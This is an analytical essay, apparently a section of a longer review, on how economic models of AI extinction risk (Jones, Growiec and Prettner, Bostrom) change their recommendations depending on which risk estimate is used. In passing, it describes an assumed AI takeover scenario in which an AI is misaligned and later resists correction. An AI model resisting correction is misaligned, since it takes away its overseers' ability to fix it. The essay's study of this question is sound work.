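Whether this applies to AI depends on why the panel disagrees. The sceptics and the concerned group in the structured debate exchanged evidence for weeks, yet their median estimates still ended at 0.12% and 20% respectively. They seem to disagree more because they hold rival theories than because they have different information. If one theory is roughly right, the planner's expected welfare depends on the mean of the estimates, weighted by each theory's plausibility. Pooling the odds of the two medians instead gives about 1.7%, which would suit neither group.

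### Track records and shared evidence

The modeller can also reward accuracy by updating the weights. Each time a question resolves, they multiply each forecaster's weight by the probability that forecaster gave to the actual outcome, then rescale the weights to add up to 100%.

In the 2022 tournament, for example, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm the existence of AGI by 2030, while experts gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. Weighting the two groups' median extinction estimates equally (0.38% for superforecasters and 3% for experts) gives a combined risk of 1.7%. If he does affirm it by then, the experts' weight rises to 90% and the combined risk to 2.7%. If he does not, their weight falls to 48% and the combined risk to 1.6%.

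This assumes that forecasters who are right about AI's arrival are also right about its danger, but accuracy in the tournament has so far shown no link with views on long-run risk. Accuracy also differed too little to justify very unequal weights. Among groups of participants such as superforecasters and domain experts, the most and least accurate were only 0.18 standard deviations apart. On short-range questions, the median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, so combining forecasts helped far more than choosing among forecasters would have.

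Shared evidence is a separate reason for unequal weights. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, show that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones. If n people make errors of the same typical size, with a correlation of r between any two of them, the equivalent number is

n/[1 + (n − 1)r]

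which can never exceed 1/r. With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,321 researchers who answered the basic survey question would be worth about five independent judges.

Treating similar language models as separate panel members can distort the combined estimate. Suppose we add the 241 models from Kauk's study to the invented panel, and each answers 10%. Counting each as a full member raises the median from 1% to 10% and the pooled odds from 2.0% to 9.4%. If their shared training data means they should count as only two members, the median stays at 1% and the pooled odds rise to 2.6%.

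The same correction can raise the estimated risk. If the nine optimists rely on one argument and count as only two independent people, the mean rises from 9.9% to 31%. Nobody has measured these correlations for AI risk, so a modeller has to guess them or report results for several values.

### Why disagreement makes the hazard fall

With a yearly hazard, averaging the rates themselves overstates the long-run risk. Suppose a planner gives equal weight to two views, one that the hazard is 0.01% a year and the other that it is 2%. Each view holds that its rate is constant. The chance of surviving t years is the average of the two survival probabilities:

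S(t) = ½e^(−0.0001t) + ½e^(−0.02t)

The combined hazard is the rate at which this curve falls, divided by its height. It equals an average of the two rates, with each view weighted by its probability given that humanity has survived so far.

| Years survived | Weight on the 0.01% view | Combined hazard | Risk so far | Risk so far at a constant 1.005% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.0% | 0% | 0% |
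| 10 | 55% | 0.91% | 9% | 10% |
| 50 | 73% | 0.55% | 32% | 39% |
| 100 | 88% | 0.25% | 44% | 63% |
| 200 | 98% | 0.05% | 50% | 87% |

Survival is evidence for the lower rate. Of 500 imaginary worlds at the lower rate, about 495 would still have people after a century, compared with about 68 of 500 at the higher rate.

Engineers know this pattern well. *On the Statistical Modeling and Analysis of Repairable Systems* (2007) describes Proschan's study of failures in a group of aircraft. Each plane's record fitted a constant failure rate, but the pooled data seemed to show the rate falling over time because the planes had different rates. *A stochastic evolutionary model generating a mixture of exponential distributions* (2015) explains that, in general, the failure rate of such a mixture falls towards the lowest rate in it.

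The hazard falls because the planner gives more weight to the lower estimate with each year survived. The danger itself stays constant under either estimate, so a model that treats the decline as real would wrongly conclude that postponing a risky technology makes it safer. Survival is also evidence about which rate is right only while the danger exists. If the hazard starts when transformative AI arrives, surviving the years before then should not change the planner's estimate.

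Conflicting estimates of one danger are also combined differently from estimates of two separate dangers. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026), a study of hard-drive failures, distinguishes a mixture, in which survival probabilities are averaged, from competing risks, in which hazards are added. If AI posed a hazard of 2% a year and something else posed one of 0.01%, the total would be 2.01% a year and the risk over a century would be 87%. This is about double the 44% that results when the two rates are conflicting estimates of the hazard from AI alone.

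A mixture also suits an undated p(doom) of 10%, because a constant positive hazard makes extinction eventually certain. A modeller can put 10% weight on a high hazard and 90% on none. The cumulative hazard then levels off at −ln(0.9), or about 0.105, and the chance of surviving forever is 90%.

For a model that accepts only a constant hazard, the right substitute depends on the discount rate. With constant wellbeing, a future with hazard h is worth u/(ρ + h), so the planner should average these values and find the single hazard that gives the same result:

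h = 1/E[1/(ρ + h)] − ρ

where the h on the right stands for each possible rate and E means the weighted average. For the two views above, this gives 0.76% a year when ρ is 3%, but only 0.11% when ρ is 0.1%. Using the simple average of 1.005% would overstate the loss of value in both cases. At the higher discount rate the loss would be 25% instead of 20%, and at the lower one 91% instead of 52%.

### Weitzman's result on discount rates

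Economists met the same algebra in a debate about climate policy. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, Weitzman (1998) argued that when the right discount rate is unknown, distant benefits should be valued by averaging the discount factors (what one dollar at a future date is worth today) under the possible rates, then calculating the combined rate from that average. With equal weight on 1% and 7%, the combined rate, averaged over the whole period, is 4.0% for one year, 1.7% for a century and 1.2% for 400 years.

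This result also applies to hazards if each discount factor is replaced with a survival probability. Weitzman also showed that when the possible rates are constant, the combined rate falls at a speed equal, at any moment, to their variance under the current weights. In the hazard example, the two rates each lie 0.995 percentage points from their average, so the combined hazard initially falls by about 0.01 percentage points a year. That matches the fall from 1.0% to 0.91% in the first decade.

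The argument is easier to defend for hazards than for discount rates. *Should we discount the far-distant future at its lowest possible rate?* objects that Weitzman arbitrarily assumed people should accept any investment with a positive expected present value. In *How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?*, Gollier and Weitzman (2010) discuss an equally plausible method that seemed to give the opposite answer, and conclude that the long-run rate still declines when people plan their consumption optimally. Averaging survival probabilities requires no assumption about how people invest or consume, because the overall chance of surviving is by definition the probability-weighted average of the chances under each possible hazard.

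A modeller still has to decide whether experts disagree because they hold different values or because their forecasts contain errors. Weitzman (2001), in *Gamma Discounting*, surveyed 2,160 economists and found that their disagreement made the combined discount rate decline significantly over time. Freeman and Groom (2014), in *Positively gamma discounting*, reply that the size of the decline depends on how the economists understood the question. If they were stating ethical views, adding respondents does not reduce the disagreement, and the combined rate for 400 years is 32% of the short-run rate. If they were making noisy forecasts of one true interest rate, their errors partly cancel out. Even if the whole survey contained only as much information as 12 independent experts would provide, the 400-year rate would be 72% of the short-run rate.

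Suppose a large panel splits evenly between annual hazards of 0.01% and 2%. If the answers are noisy measurements, together as informative as 12 independent ones, the true hazard is probably near 1%, and Freeman and Groom's formula puts the risk over a century at about 62%. If the answers represent two rival theories, the risk is 44%. The lower figure seems better here, even though extinction risk is a question of fact, like a future interest rate, which is a reason to treat the answers as measurements. Errors cancel only if they are largely independent, and members of each camp tend to share their starting assumptions. Also, nobody on this panel believes the hazard is 1%.

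### Keeping a distribution

A modeller can keep the whole distribution of estimates instead of choosing one number. This makes no difference if the planner must decide today about a one-off risk, because only the mean matters. The distribution becomes useful when the planner can learn more before deciding. On the invented panel, declining the AI yields 325. If research could first reveal which member was right, the planner would use the AI nine times out of ten, for an expected value of 337. The research is therefore worth nearly 4% of the value of the future without AI. It would be worth nothing if all ten members had said 9.9%, even though the mean would be the same.

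Jones draws the starting risk and other parameters at random many times, finds the best level of safety spending for each draw, and averages the results to get 8.1% of GDP. That average describes planners who know their parameters before choosing how much to spend. A planner who must choose without knowing them should maximise average welfare over all the draws, which generally leads to a different level of spending. If only the starting risk were uncertain, this planner would spend as though that risk equalled its mean.

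Another option, which *Opinion pooling* surveys, is to keep a set of probabilities without weighting them. The set often doesn't settle the decision. On the invented panel, using the AI is the better choice if the risk is 1%, but declining is better if it is 90%. If the rule were to decline whenever any estimate exceeds the break-even risk, the highest estimate would always determine the decision.

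A distribution also depends on where the modeller cuts it off. Jones's main simulations treat every starting risk between 0% and 2% as equally likely, so the mean is 1% and both survey medians fall outside the range. Another set extends the range to 10%, which raises the mean to 5%, but many researchers gave answers above 10%.

Even a small weight on the missing values matters. If the planner keeps 90% of the weight on the range from 0% to 2% and spreads the other 10% evenly from 2% to 100%, the mean risk rises from 1% to 6%. A strict upper limit also prevents the planner from learning that the danger is greater, because Bayes' rule can never raise the estimate past 2% if the planner gives no weight to risks above 2%.

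## How the choice of source changes what the models recommend

The estimates a modeller is most likely to use range from the superforecasters' 0.38% to Geoffrey Hinton's 50%, with the AI researchers' median of 5% and mean of 16.2% in between. In some models, moving from one figure to the next reverses the recommendation, while in others nearly all the figures give the same one. To compare the models consistently, we can treat each figure as a probability of extinction, although the researchers' answers also cover disempowerment and most of the figures allow for the chance that advanced AI never arrives.

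### How long to run the AI

In the first model of *The A.I. Dilemma*, a planner chooses how many years to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but carries a constant hazard of catastrophe. Jones published results for two hazard rates.

| γ | Years of use at 1% a year | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction | Years of use at 2% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% | 0 |
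| 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% | 0 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 27% | 2% | 0 |

The last column is zero because 2% a year exceeds the limit of 1.67% a year derived earlier (10% growth divided by a value of life of 6).

With γ at 1, known as log utility, a short formula gives the running time for any lower hazard. After T years of growth, a year of life is worth 6 + 0.1T times yearly consumption, and the planner stops when this reaches 0.1/h. Solving for T gives

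T = 1/h − 60

At 1% a year this is 40 years. At 2% it is −10, so the planner never starts.

Yoshua Bengio gave no time frame for his 20% estimate, and the model's recommendation depends on the one chosen. Spread over ten years, the estimate is a hazard of 2.23% a year, and the planner never starts the AI. Spread over the 74 years to 2100, it is 0.30% a year, and the planner runs the AI for about 270 years. These cases and those in the next table apply Jones's formulas to the sources' figures; Jones did not run them. In the table, the long period is 78 years for the superforecasters, 100 for the survey and 74 for Bengio and Hinton.

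| Source | Long period, γ = 1 | Long period, γ = 2 | Ten years, γ = 1 | Ten years, γ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 20,400 years | 57 years | 2,570 years | 36 years |
| Survey median, 5% | 1,890 years | 33 years | 135 years | 11 years |
| Survey mean, 16.2% | 506 years | 21 years | never start | never start |
| Bengio, 20% | 272 years | 16 years | never start | never start |
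| Hinton, 50% | 47 years | 5 years | never start | never start |

The assumed period matters more here than the source of the estimate. If the risk is spread over ten years, the planner uses no AI when the estimate is above 15%. Over 74 years, the limit is 71%, so the planner would use some AI even at Hinton's figure.

The longest running times are absurd, since 272 years of 10% growth would multiply consumption by about 600 billion. Oddly, under log utility, the cumulative hazard the planner accepts (hT, or 1 − 60h) rises as the AI becomes safer. A planner who trusts Hinton accepts a 36% total chance of extinction, while one who trusts the superforecasters accepts 63%. With γ at 2, the planner never accepts more than about 5.4% in total, whatever the source. The choice of source then changes how many years of growth people get but has little effect on their total risk of extinction.

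The 1.67% limit also depends on assumptions about the economy, including its growth rate. If AI brought growth of 30% a year, as some of its advocates expect, the limit would rise to 5% a year, or 39% over a decade, and Bengio's ten-year figure would fall within it. Even that growth would not justify the highest figures. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a range of 25% to 75% over 18 months, and describes both ends as inputs to a scenario rather than estimates of the real risk. In Jones's model, consumption would have to grow by about 115% a year to justify the 25% risk and 550% a year to justify the 75% risk.

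The other assumption is that the planner represents an average American. Jones points out that poorer people gain more from growth and should be more willing to gamble. At γ = 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own consumption, and their limit is 4% a year. Someone who consumes twice the average has a limit of 0.77%. If Bengio's 20% applies to the next ten years and AI raises everybody's consumption at the same rate, only people who consume less than about $31,000 a year would want to start the AI.

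### Whether to take a single gamble

Jones's second model gives a break-even risk instead of a running time. The planner uses the AI if the one-off chance of extinction is below the break-even risk. The table shows the break-even risks Jones published for growth of 10% a year, and the verdicts come from comparing them with each source's estimate.

| Setting | Break-even risk | 0.38% | 5% | 16.2% | 50% |
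|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1.01 | 35% | use | use | use | refuse |
| γ = 2 | 4.9% | use | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| γ = 3 | 1.9% | use | refuse | refuse | refuse |
| γ = 1.01, AI halves mortality | 57% | use | use | use | use |
| γ = 2, AI halves mortality | 29% | use | use | use | refuse |
| γ = 3, AI halves mortality | 26.5% | use | use | use | refuse |

The superforecasters' figure leads to the same decision in every row, and Hinton's does in all but one. With the two survey figures, the decision depends more on the other assumptions. At γ = 2, the survey median exceeds the break-even by only about a tenth of a percentage point, far less than the rounding in people's answers. If AI instead brought infinite consumption immediately, the published break-even would be 7.1%, and the planner would accept the median risk.

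A yes or no also conceals how much is at stake. At γ = 2, using the AI changes expected welfare as follows:

- by +4.7% if the superforecasters are right
- by −0.1% if the survey median is right
- by −12% if the survey mean is right
- by −47% if Hinton is right

The decision hardly matters for a planner who believes the median estimate. But trusting the superforecasters when Hinton is right causes a loss ten times as large as the opposite mistake.

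Adjusting a source's estimate can also affect the recommendation more than replacing the source. Dividing the superforecasters' 0.38% risk by their 2.75% chance of explosive growth gives a conditional risk of 14%, which would change the recommendation from "use" to "refuse" at γ = 2 and γ = 3. When asked directly, they put the conditional risk at 1%, which would leave the recommendation at "use".

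Even a small fall in mortality can change whether the risk is acceptable. At γ = 2, the survey median becomes acceptable if AI cuts the death rate by about 0.25%. The survey mean requires a cut of 23%, which would raise life expectancy in the model from 100 to about 130 years. Hinton's 50% is acceptable only if life expectancy rises to about 1,600 years. A modeller with a high estimate of the risk therefore needs an estimate of AI's medical benefits as much as a better p(doom).

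Those benefits matter even more to a planner who cares about the distant future. Jones lowers the discount rate net of births from 1% to −0.45% a year, in a case where AI brings infinite consumption and γ is 2. If mortality doesn't change, the break-even risk falls from 7.1% to 3.1%, and the model no longer recommends using AI at the survey median. If AI halves mortality, the break-even risk rises from 30% to 91%, and the model recommends using AI under all four sources' estimates. The increase is partly because Jones holds the birth rate constant, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever. But even if the same number of people were born each year and nobody discounted the future, doubling their lifespans would justify an extinction risk of up to 50%.

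### How much to spend on safety

In the 2025 paper, Jones takes AI's development as given and calculates what share of GDP people should spend each year to make it safer. The optimal share is 8.3% for a starting risk of 0.5%, 15.8% for 1% and 23.2% for 2%. With a starting risk of 1%, ten years of spending reduces the risk to 0.67%.

The same formula gives the shares below for the sources' own figures. The first two columns spread each probability over its long period and use only the part that falls in the next ten years. The last column puts the whole probability in those ten years. The 3% is the median estimate of the AI experts in the 2022 tournament.

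| Source | Risk in ten years, if spread evenly | Share of GDP | Share of GDP if all the risk falls in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 0.05% | 0% | 5.3% |
| Tournament's AI experts, 3% | 0.39% | 5.6% | 27% |
| Survey median, 5% | 0.51% | 8.6% | 33% |
| Survey mean, 16.2% | 1.75% | 22% | 44% |
| Hinton, 50% | 8.9% | 38% | 55% |

Spending rises much more slowly than risk because each additional dollar removes less risk than the one before, and because giving up consumption hurts more as people have less of it left. The highest figure in the last column is ten times the lowest, although the risk is about 130 times as high.

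The choice of source matters most near the bottom of the range, because recommended spending falls to zero when the starting risk is below about 0.24% per decade. A constant risk at that rate adds up to about 2.3% over a century. The tournament's experts give estimates above this level and its superforecasters give estimates far below it, so whether the model recommends any safety spending depends on which group is used. Jones's own approximation puts the cutoff slightly higher, at about 0.33% per decade, which is still between the two groups' estimates.

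Even the superforecasters' low estimate can justify some spending if people care enough about future generations. In the baseline, people care only about their own lives. Jones also considers a case in which they value one future generation as large as today's population, with each life worth twice the remaining life of an average American. This raises the justified spending at a 1% risk from 15.8% to 29.5% of GDP. The superforecasters' 0.05% risk still justifies no spending in this case, but it would justify some if people gave the same weight to two such generations.

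Jones's ten million simulations with randomly drawn parameters give these results.

| Simulation | Average share of GDP | Runs with no spending | Runs with at least 1% of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk from 0% to 2% | 8.1% | 33% | 65% |
| Same, valuing one future generation | 18.4% | 15% | 84% |
| Risk from 0% to 10% | 20.7% | 13% | 87% |

These ranges give the superforecasters' estimates very little weight, though they may look neutral. Only 2.4% of runs in the first simulation, and 0.5% in the last, have a risk of 0.05% or less. A modeller who gave the superforecasters' view an even chance of being right would find far more runs with no spending.

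In an interview with Gilson (2026), Jones said that the right amount to spend is far above current spending. According to Gilson, the model suggests spending at least 1% of American GDP, or more than $310 billion a year. That is a fair summary for anyone who accepts a risk near 1% over the next decade or so, but the conclusion does not hold for a self-interested planner who spreads the superforecasters' estimate evenly to 2100.

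### Models in which the source seems not to matter

Growiec and Prettner reach a much stricter conclusion. In their main example, where γ is 1.5, ρ is 3% and transformative AI raises growth to 30% a year, the planner should develop the AI only if the chance of immediate extinction is below 0.28%. One sentence in the paper gives this cutoff as 0.0028%, but the table it describes lists 0.0028 as a fraction, or 0.28%, and the later discussion also uses 0.28%. Every estimate they list except Yann LeCun's is above the cutoff, so a planner who used any of the others would decide against developing the AI.

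This result is weakened by applying to risk that arrives all at once. Growiec and Prettner also consider a hazard that rises with consumption towards a ceiling, and with the same settings the planner can accept a ceiling of up to 0.0088% a year. The superforecasters' 0.38%, spread over the years to 2100, is 0.0049% a year. The planner would therefore accept the AI if the superforecasters' risk came gradually, but refuse it if the same risk came on the first day.

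The more serious weakness is how they measure consumption. They express consumption as a multiple of the minimum people need to survive, and wellbeing depends on that multiple. Their published cutoffs imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times the minimum, which would fit if they measured yearly consumption in dollars and set the minimum at one dollar a year. On that scale, people with γ = 1.5 already have 99.5% of the wellbeing that infinite wealth could bring, so they have almost nothing to gain from growth and accept almost no risk for it.

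The same scale makes a year of life worth about 430 times yearly consumption, whereas Jones uses a ratio of 6 based on American data. If we choose the scale to match Jones's ratio and keep everything else the same, the cutoff rises from 0.28% to about 16% at γ = 1.5, and from 0.001% to about 8% at γ = 2. The planner would then accept a risk equal to the survey median in both cases. At γ = 1.5, the survey mean would be only slightly above the cutoff. Growiec and Prettner describe their results as robust to a wide range of parameters, but they do not vary this scale.

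They also argue that even LeCun's low estimate would justify spending at least 10% of consumption every year to remove the risk. Their calculation assumes an AI takeover, with a 1% chance that the AI is misaligned at first and a 1% chance that it later resists correction. The combined risk is about 2%, or 200 times the 0.01% they list for LeCun. The 10% is therefore what people should pay if they share the paper's illustrative version of LeCun's views but know that an AI takeover is coming.

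The choice of source matters just as little in Bostrom's comparison of 40 years of remaining life with 1,400, but the recommendation is reversed. The break-even probability of catastrophe is 97%, and nearly every published estimate is lower, including all those in the tables above, so most pessimists should still prefer an immediate launch to none.

This 97% depends on giving a year of life in the distant future the same weight as a year now. With a discount rate of 3%, which Bostrom uses in later models, the break-even becomes

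1 − (1/1,400 + 0.03)/(1/40 + 0.03) ≈ 44%

and Hinton's estimate is too high. If a successful launch added only 20 years to people's lives, the break-even would be 33% without any discounting. Better lives would push it up again. If life after the launch were twice as good, the 44% would become 72%.

Discounting also widens the disagreement between young and old. Without it, the break-even risk is 99% for someone with ten years left to live and 96% for someone with sixty, so they would make the same choice under almost every source's estimate. At a 3% discount rate, the break-even risks fall to 76% and 34%, so only the older person would accept Hinton's 50% risk.

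Using Bostrom's life expectancy of 1,400 years after a successful launch also raises the break-even in Jones's one-off model, to just under 50% with γ at 2, compared with Bostrom's 97%. Even if nobody ever died of ordinary causes again, it would be only 53%. Jones's break-evens are lower because his model discounts the added years and starts from a life expectancy of 100 years, while Bostrom starts from 40 remaining years.

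### Reporting the break-even risk instead

Because these estimates are so uncertain, it is sensible to solve for the highest acceptable risk, as Jones does and as Growiec and Prettner do. Economists can work out how much risk a given benefit would justify, even though they can't determine how large the risk actually is. Readers can then compare that limit with the estimate from whichever source they trust.

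A break-even risk is most useful when it is far from all plausible estimates. A break-even of 0.001% or 97% would nearly settle the recommendation if the model's assumptions were sound. Jones's 4.9% falls in the middle of the estimates, so the recommendation still depends on which source the reader chooses.

A break-even risk also depends on as many assumptions as a calibrated result. Jones's published values range from 0.9% to 99%, depending on γ, growth, mortality and discounting. People can easily drop these conditions when they repeat the number. In his August 2025 slides, Jones writes that the earlier paper's cutoff falls to "2% or less" when γ is 2 or 3, but the paper gives 4.9% for γ = 2 and 1.9% for γ = 3. At γ = 2, a reader who puts the risk at 3% would therefore refuse the AI based on the slides, even though the paper's cutoff supports using it.

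Readers also need to know what kind of probability the cutoff is. The 4.9% is the probability of extinction given that people use the AI, whereas a general p(doom) is neither limited to extinction nor conditional on use. Economists could make comparison easier by stating the cutoff in the form that sources use. For the model with a yearly hazard, most people would find "15% over ten years, or 71% by 2100" easier to compare with a forecast than 1.67% a year.

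The break-even risk can also be expressed as the weight a planner would have to give the pessimists before refusing the AI. Suppose either the superforecasters' 0.38% or Hinton's 50% is right. If the break-even risk is 4.9%, the planner should refuse the AI if Hinton has more than a 9% chance of being right. At γ = 3, a 3% chance is enough. If AI halves mortality and γ is 2, the chance would have to exceed 58%. Many readers will find it easier to judge whether Hinton has a 9% chance of being right than to defend a single p(doom).

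Break-even reporting can't replace calibration when deciding how much to spend on safety, because the optimal amount depends on the size of the risk. A cutoff such as 0.24% per decade helps decide only whether to spend anything. Break-even reporting also doesn't make the models ready for use in policy. Stanford GSB Insights reports Jones's warning that none of the results are predictions or prescriptions.

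### Comments on Jones's numbers

Economists who have commented on Jones's papers mostly accept the reasoning but question the inputs. In *Existential AI risk*, Judith Chevalier (2025) agrees that society should invest much more in reducing the danger, but she doubts that the usual value of a life, about $10 million, describes what people will pay to prevent extinction. That figure comes from ordinary hazards such as car accidents, and to use it, Jones has to assume that losing everyone is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths.

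Chevalier compares AI with asteroids, which could also kill people everywhere. She puts the yearly risk of an impact that destroys the United States, or a large part of it, at about 2.4 in a million. She guesses that American spending has halved this risk, so over ten years it reduces the probability by 1.2 in 100,000. With 340 million Americans and a generous cost estimate of $3 billion,

$3 billion/(0.000012 × 340 million) ≈ $0.75 million per life

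Jones's comparable figure is $7.5 million, since the danger comes after ten years, when people have fewer years left to lose.

Spending in Jones's formula depends on the risk and the value of life only through their product, so cutting the value to a tenth has the same effect as cutting the risk to a tenth. If life is valued at Chevalier's $0.75 million, neither the baseline risk of 1% nor the survey median or mean, spread over a century, would justify any spending. At the same value, Hinton's 50%, spread to 2100, would justify spending about 15% of GDP. The choice between two ways of valuing a life can matter as much as the choice between the superforecasters' estimates and the AI researchers'.

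However, the asteroid figure is weak evidence of how much people should spend. Chevalier suggests that the public may misjudge very small probabilities, and she cites a survey in which only 9% of Americans opposed asteroid defence by NASA. Countries also have a reason to let others pay. Europe spends about half as much per person as the United States, and the rest of the world spends almost nothing. She expects this incentive problem to be worse for AI, because a country that neglects safety may also gain an economic advantage.

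The economist Lashkari (2023) examines the source of the risk estimate more closely in *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”*, a set of slides dated 2023 even though it discusses the 2025 paper. The slides list several biases that may affect the survey of researchers, such as overconfidence and sensitivity to wording, and quote two critics. One calls the survey part of a well-funded panic campaign. The other, the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, complains that many questions are written from the perspective of people worried about existential risk. Neither quotation includes an estimate of how far off the answers are, and the spending model recommends 8.3% of GDP even at a risk of 0.5%, a tenth of the survey's lower median.

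Lashkari also asks how the planner should act when nobody knows the right probability. One option is to assume the worst value in a plausible set. In Jones's spending model, that would mean using Hinton's 50% or something higher, which would put spending at over half of GDP if the danger fell within ten years. In the same slides, Lashkari questions whether a planner can separate safety spending from the decision about how fast to develop AI, since many proposed safety measures would slow development.

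The online essay *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) changes the alternative to using AI by letting consumption keep growing by 2% a year after the planner switches the AI off. It also spreads the danger over time. In a case close to log utility, with a hazard of 1% a year, the optimal time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15.

Houlden's change also lowers the hazard at which the planner refuses to start. With ρ at 3%, this limit falls from 1.67% a year to 1.2% under log utility and to 0.75% at γ = 2. Hinton's 50% estimate, spread over the years to 2100, gives a hazard of 0.94% a year. At γ = 2, the recommendation for that hazard would therefore change from five years of use to none. Houlden warns against taking the exact results literally. In August 2025, Houlden added a correction to the essay's table of optimal pauses because the original code had missed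 some cases in which a pause was worthwhile.

Another objection in Lashkari's slides could overturn the one-off results. In Jones's framework, the value people place on their lives rises with income at a rate that depends on γ. The studies Lashkari cites find that a 1% rise in income increases this value by 0.5% to 1%. If a year of life is worth six times consumption, these findings imply a γ between about 0.3 and 0.8, well below the 2 or 3 that make Jones's planner cautious. Even at γ = 0.9, the break-even risk in the one-off model is 56%, higher than Hinton's estimate. At 0.8 or below, the AI future has infinite value, and the planner accepts any risk short of certain extinction.

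Lowering γ from 2 to 0.5 does not change the second model's 1.67% limit on the yearly hazard. In the spending model, it raises the optimal share of GDP to spend on safety at a 1% risk from 15.8% to about 19%, because giving up consumption hurts less. A planner with the lower γ would therefore accept almost any gamble on AI but would also spend more to make it safer.
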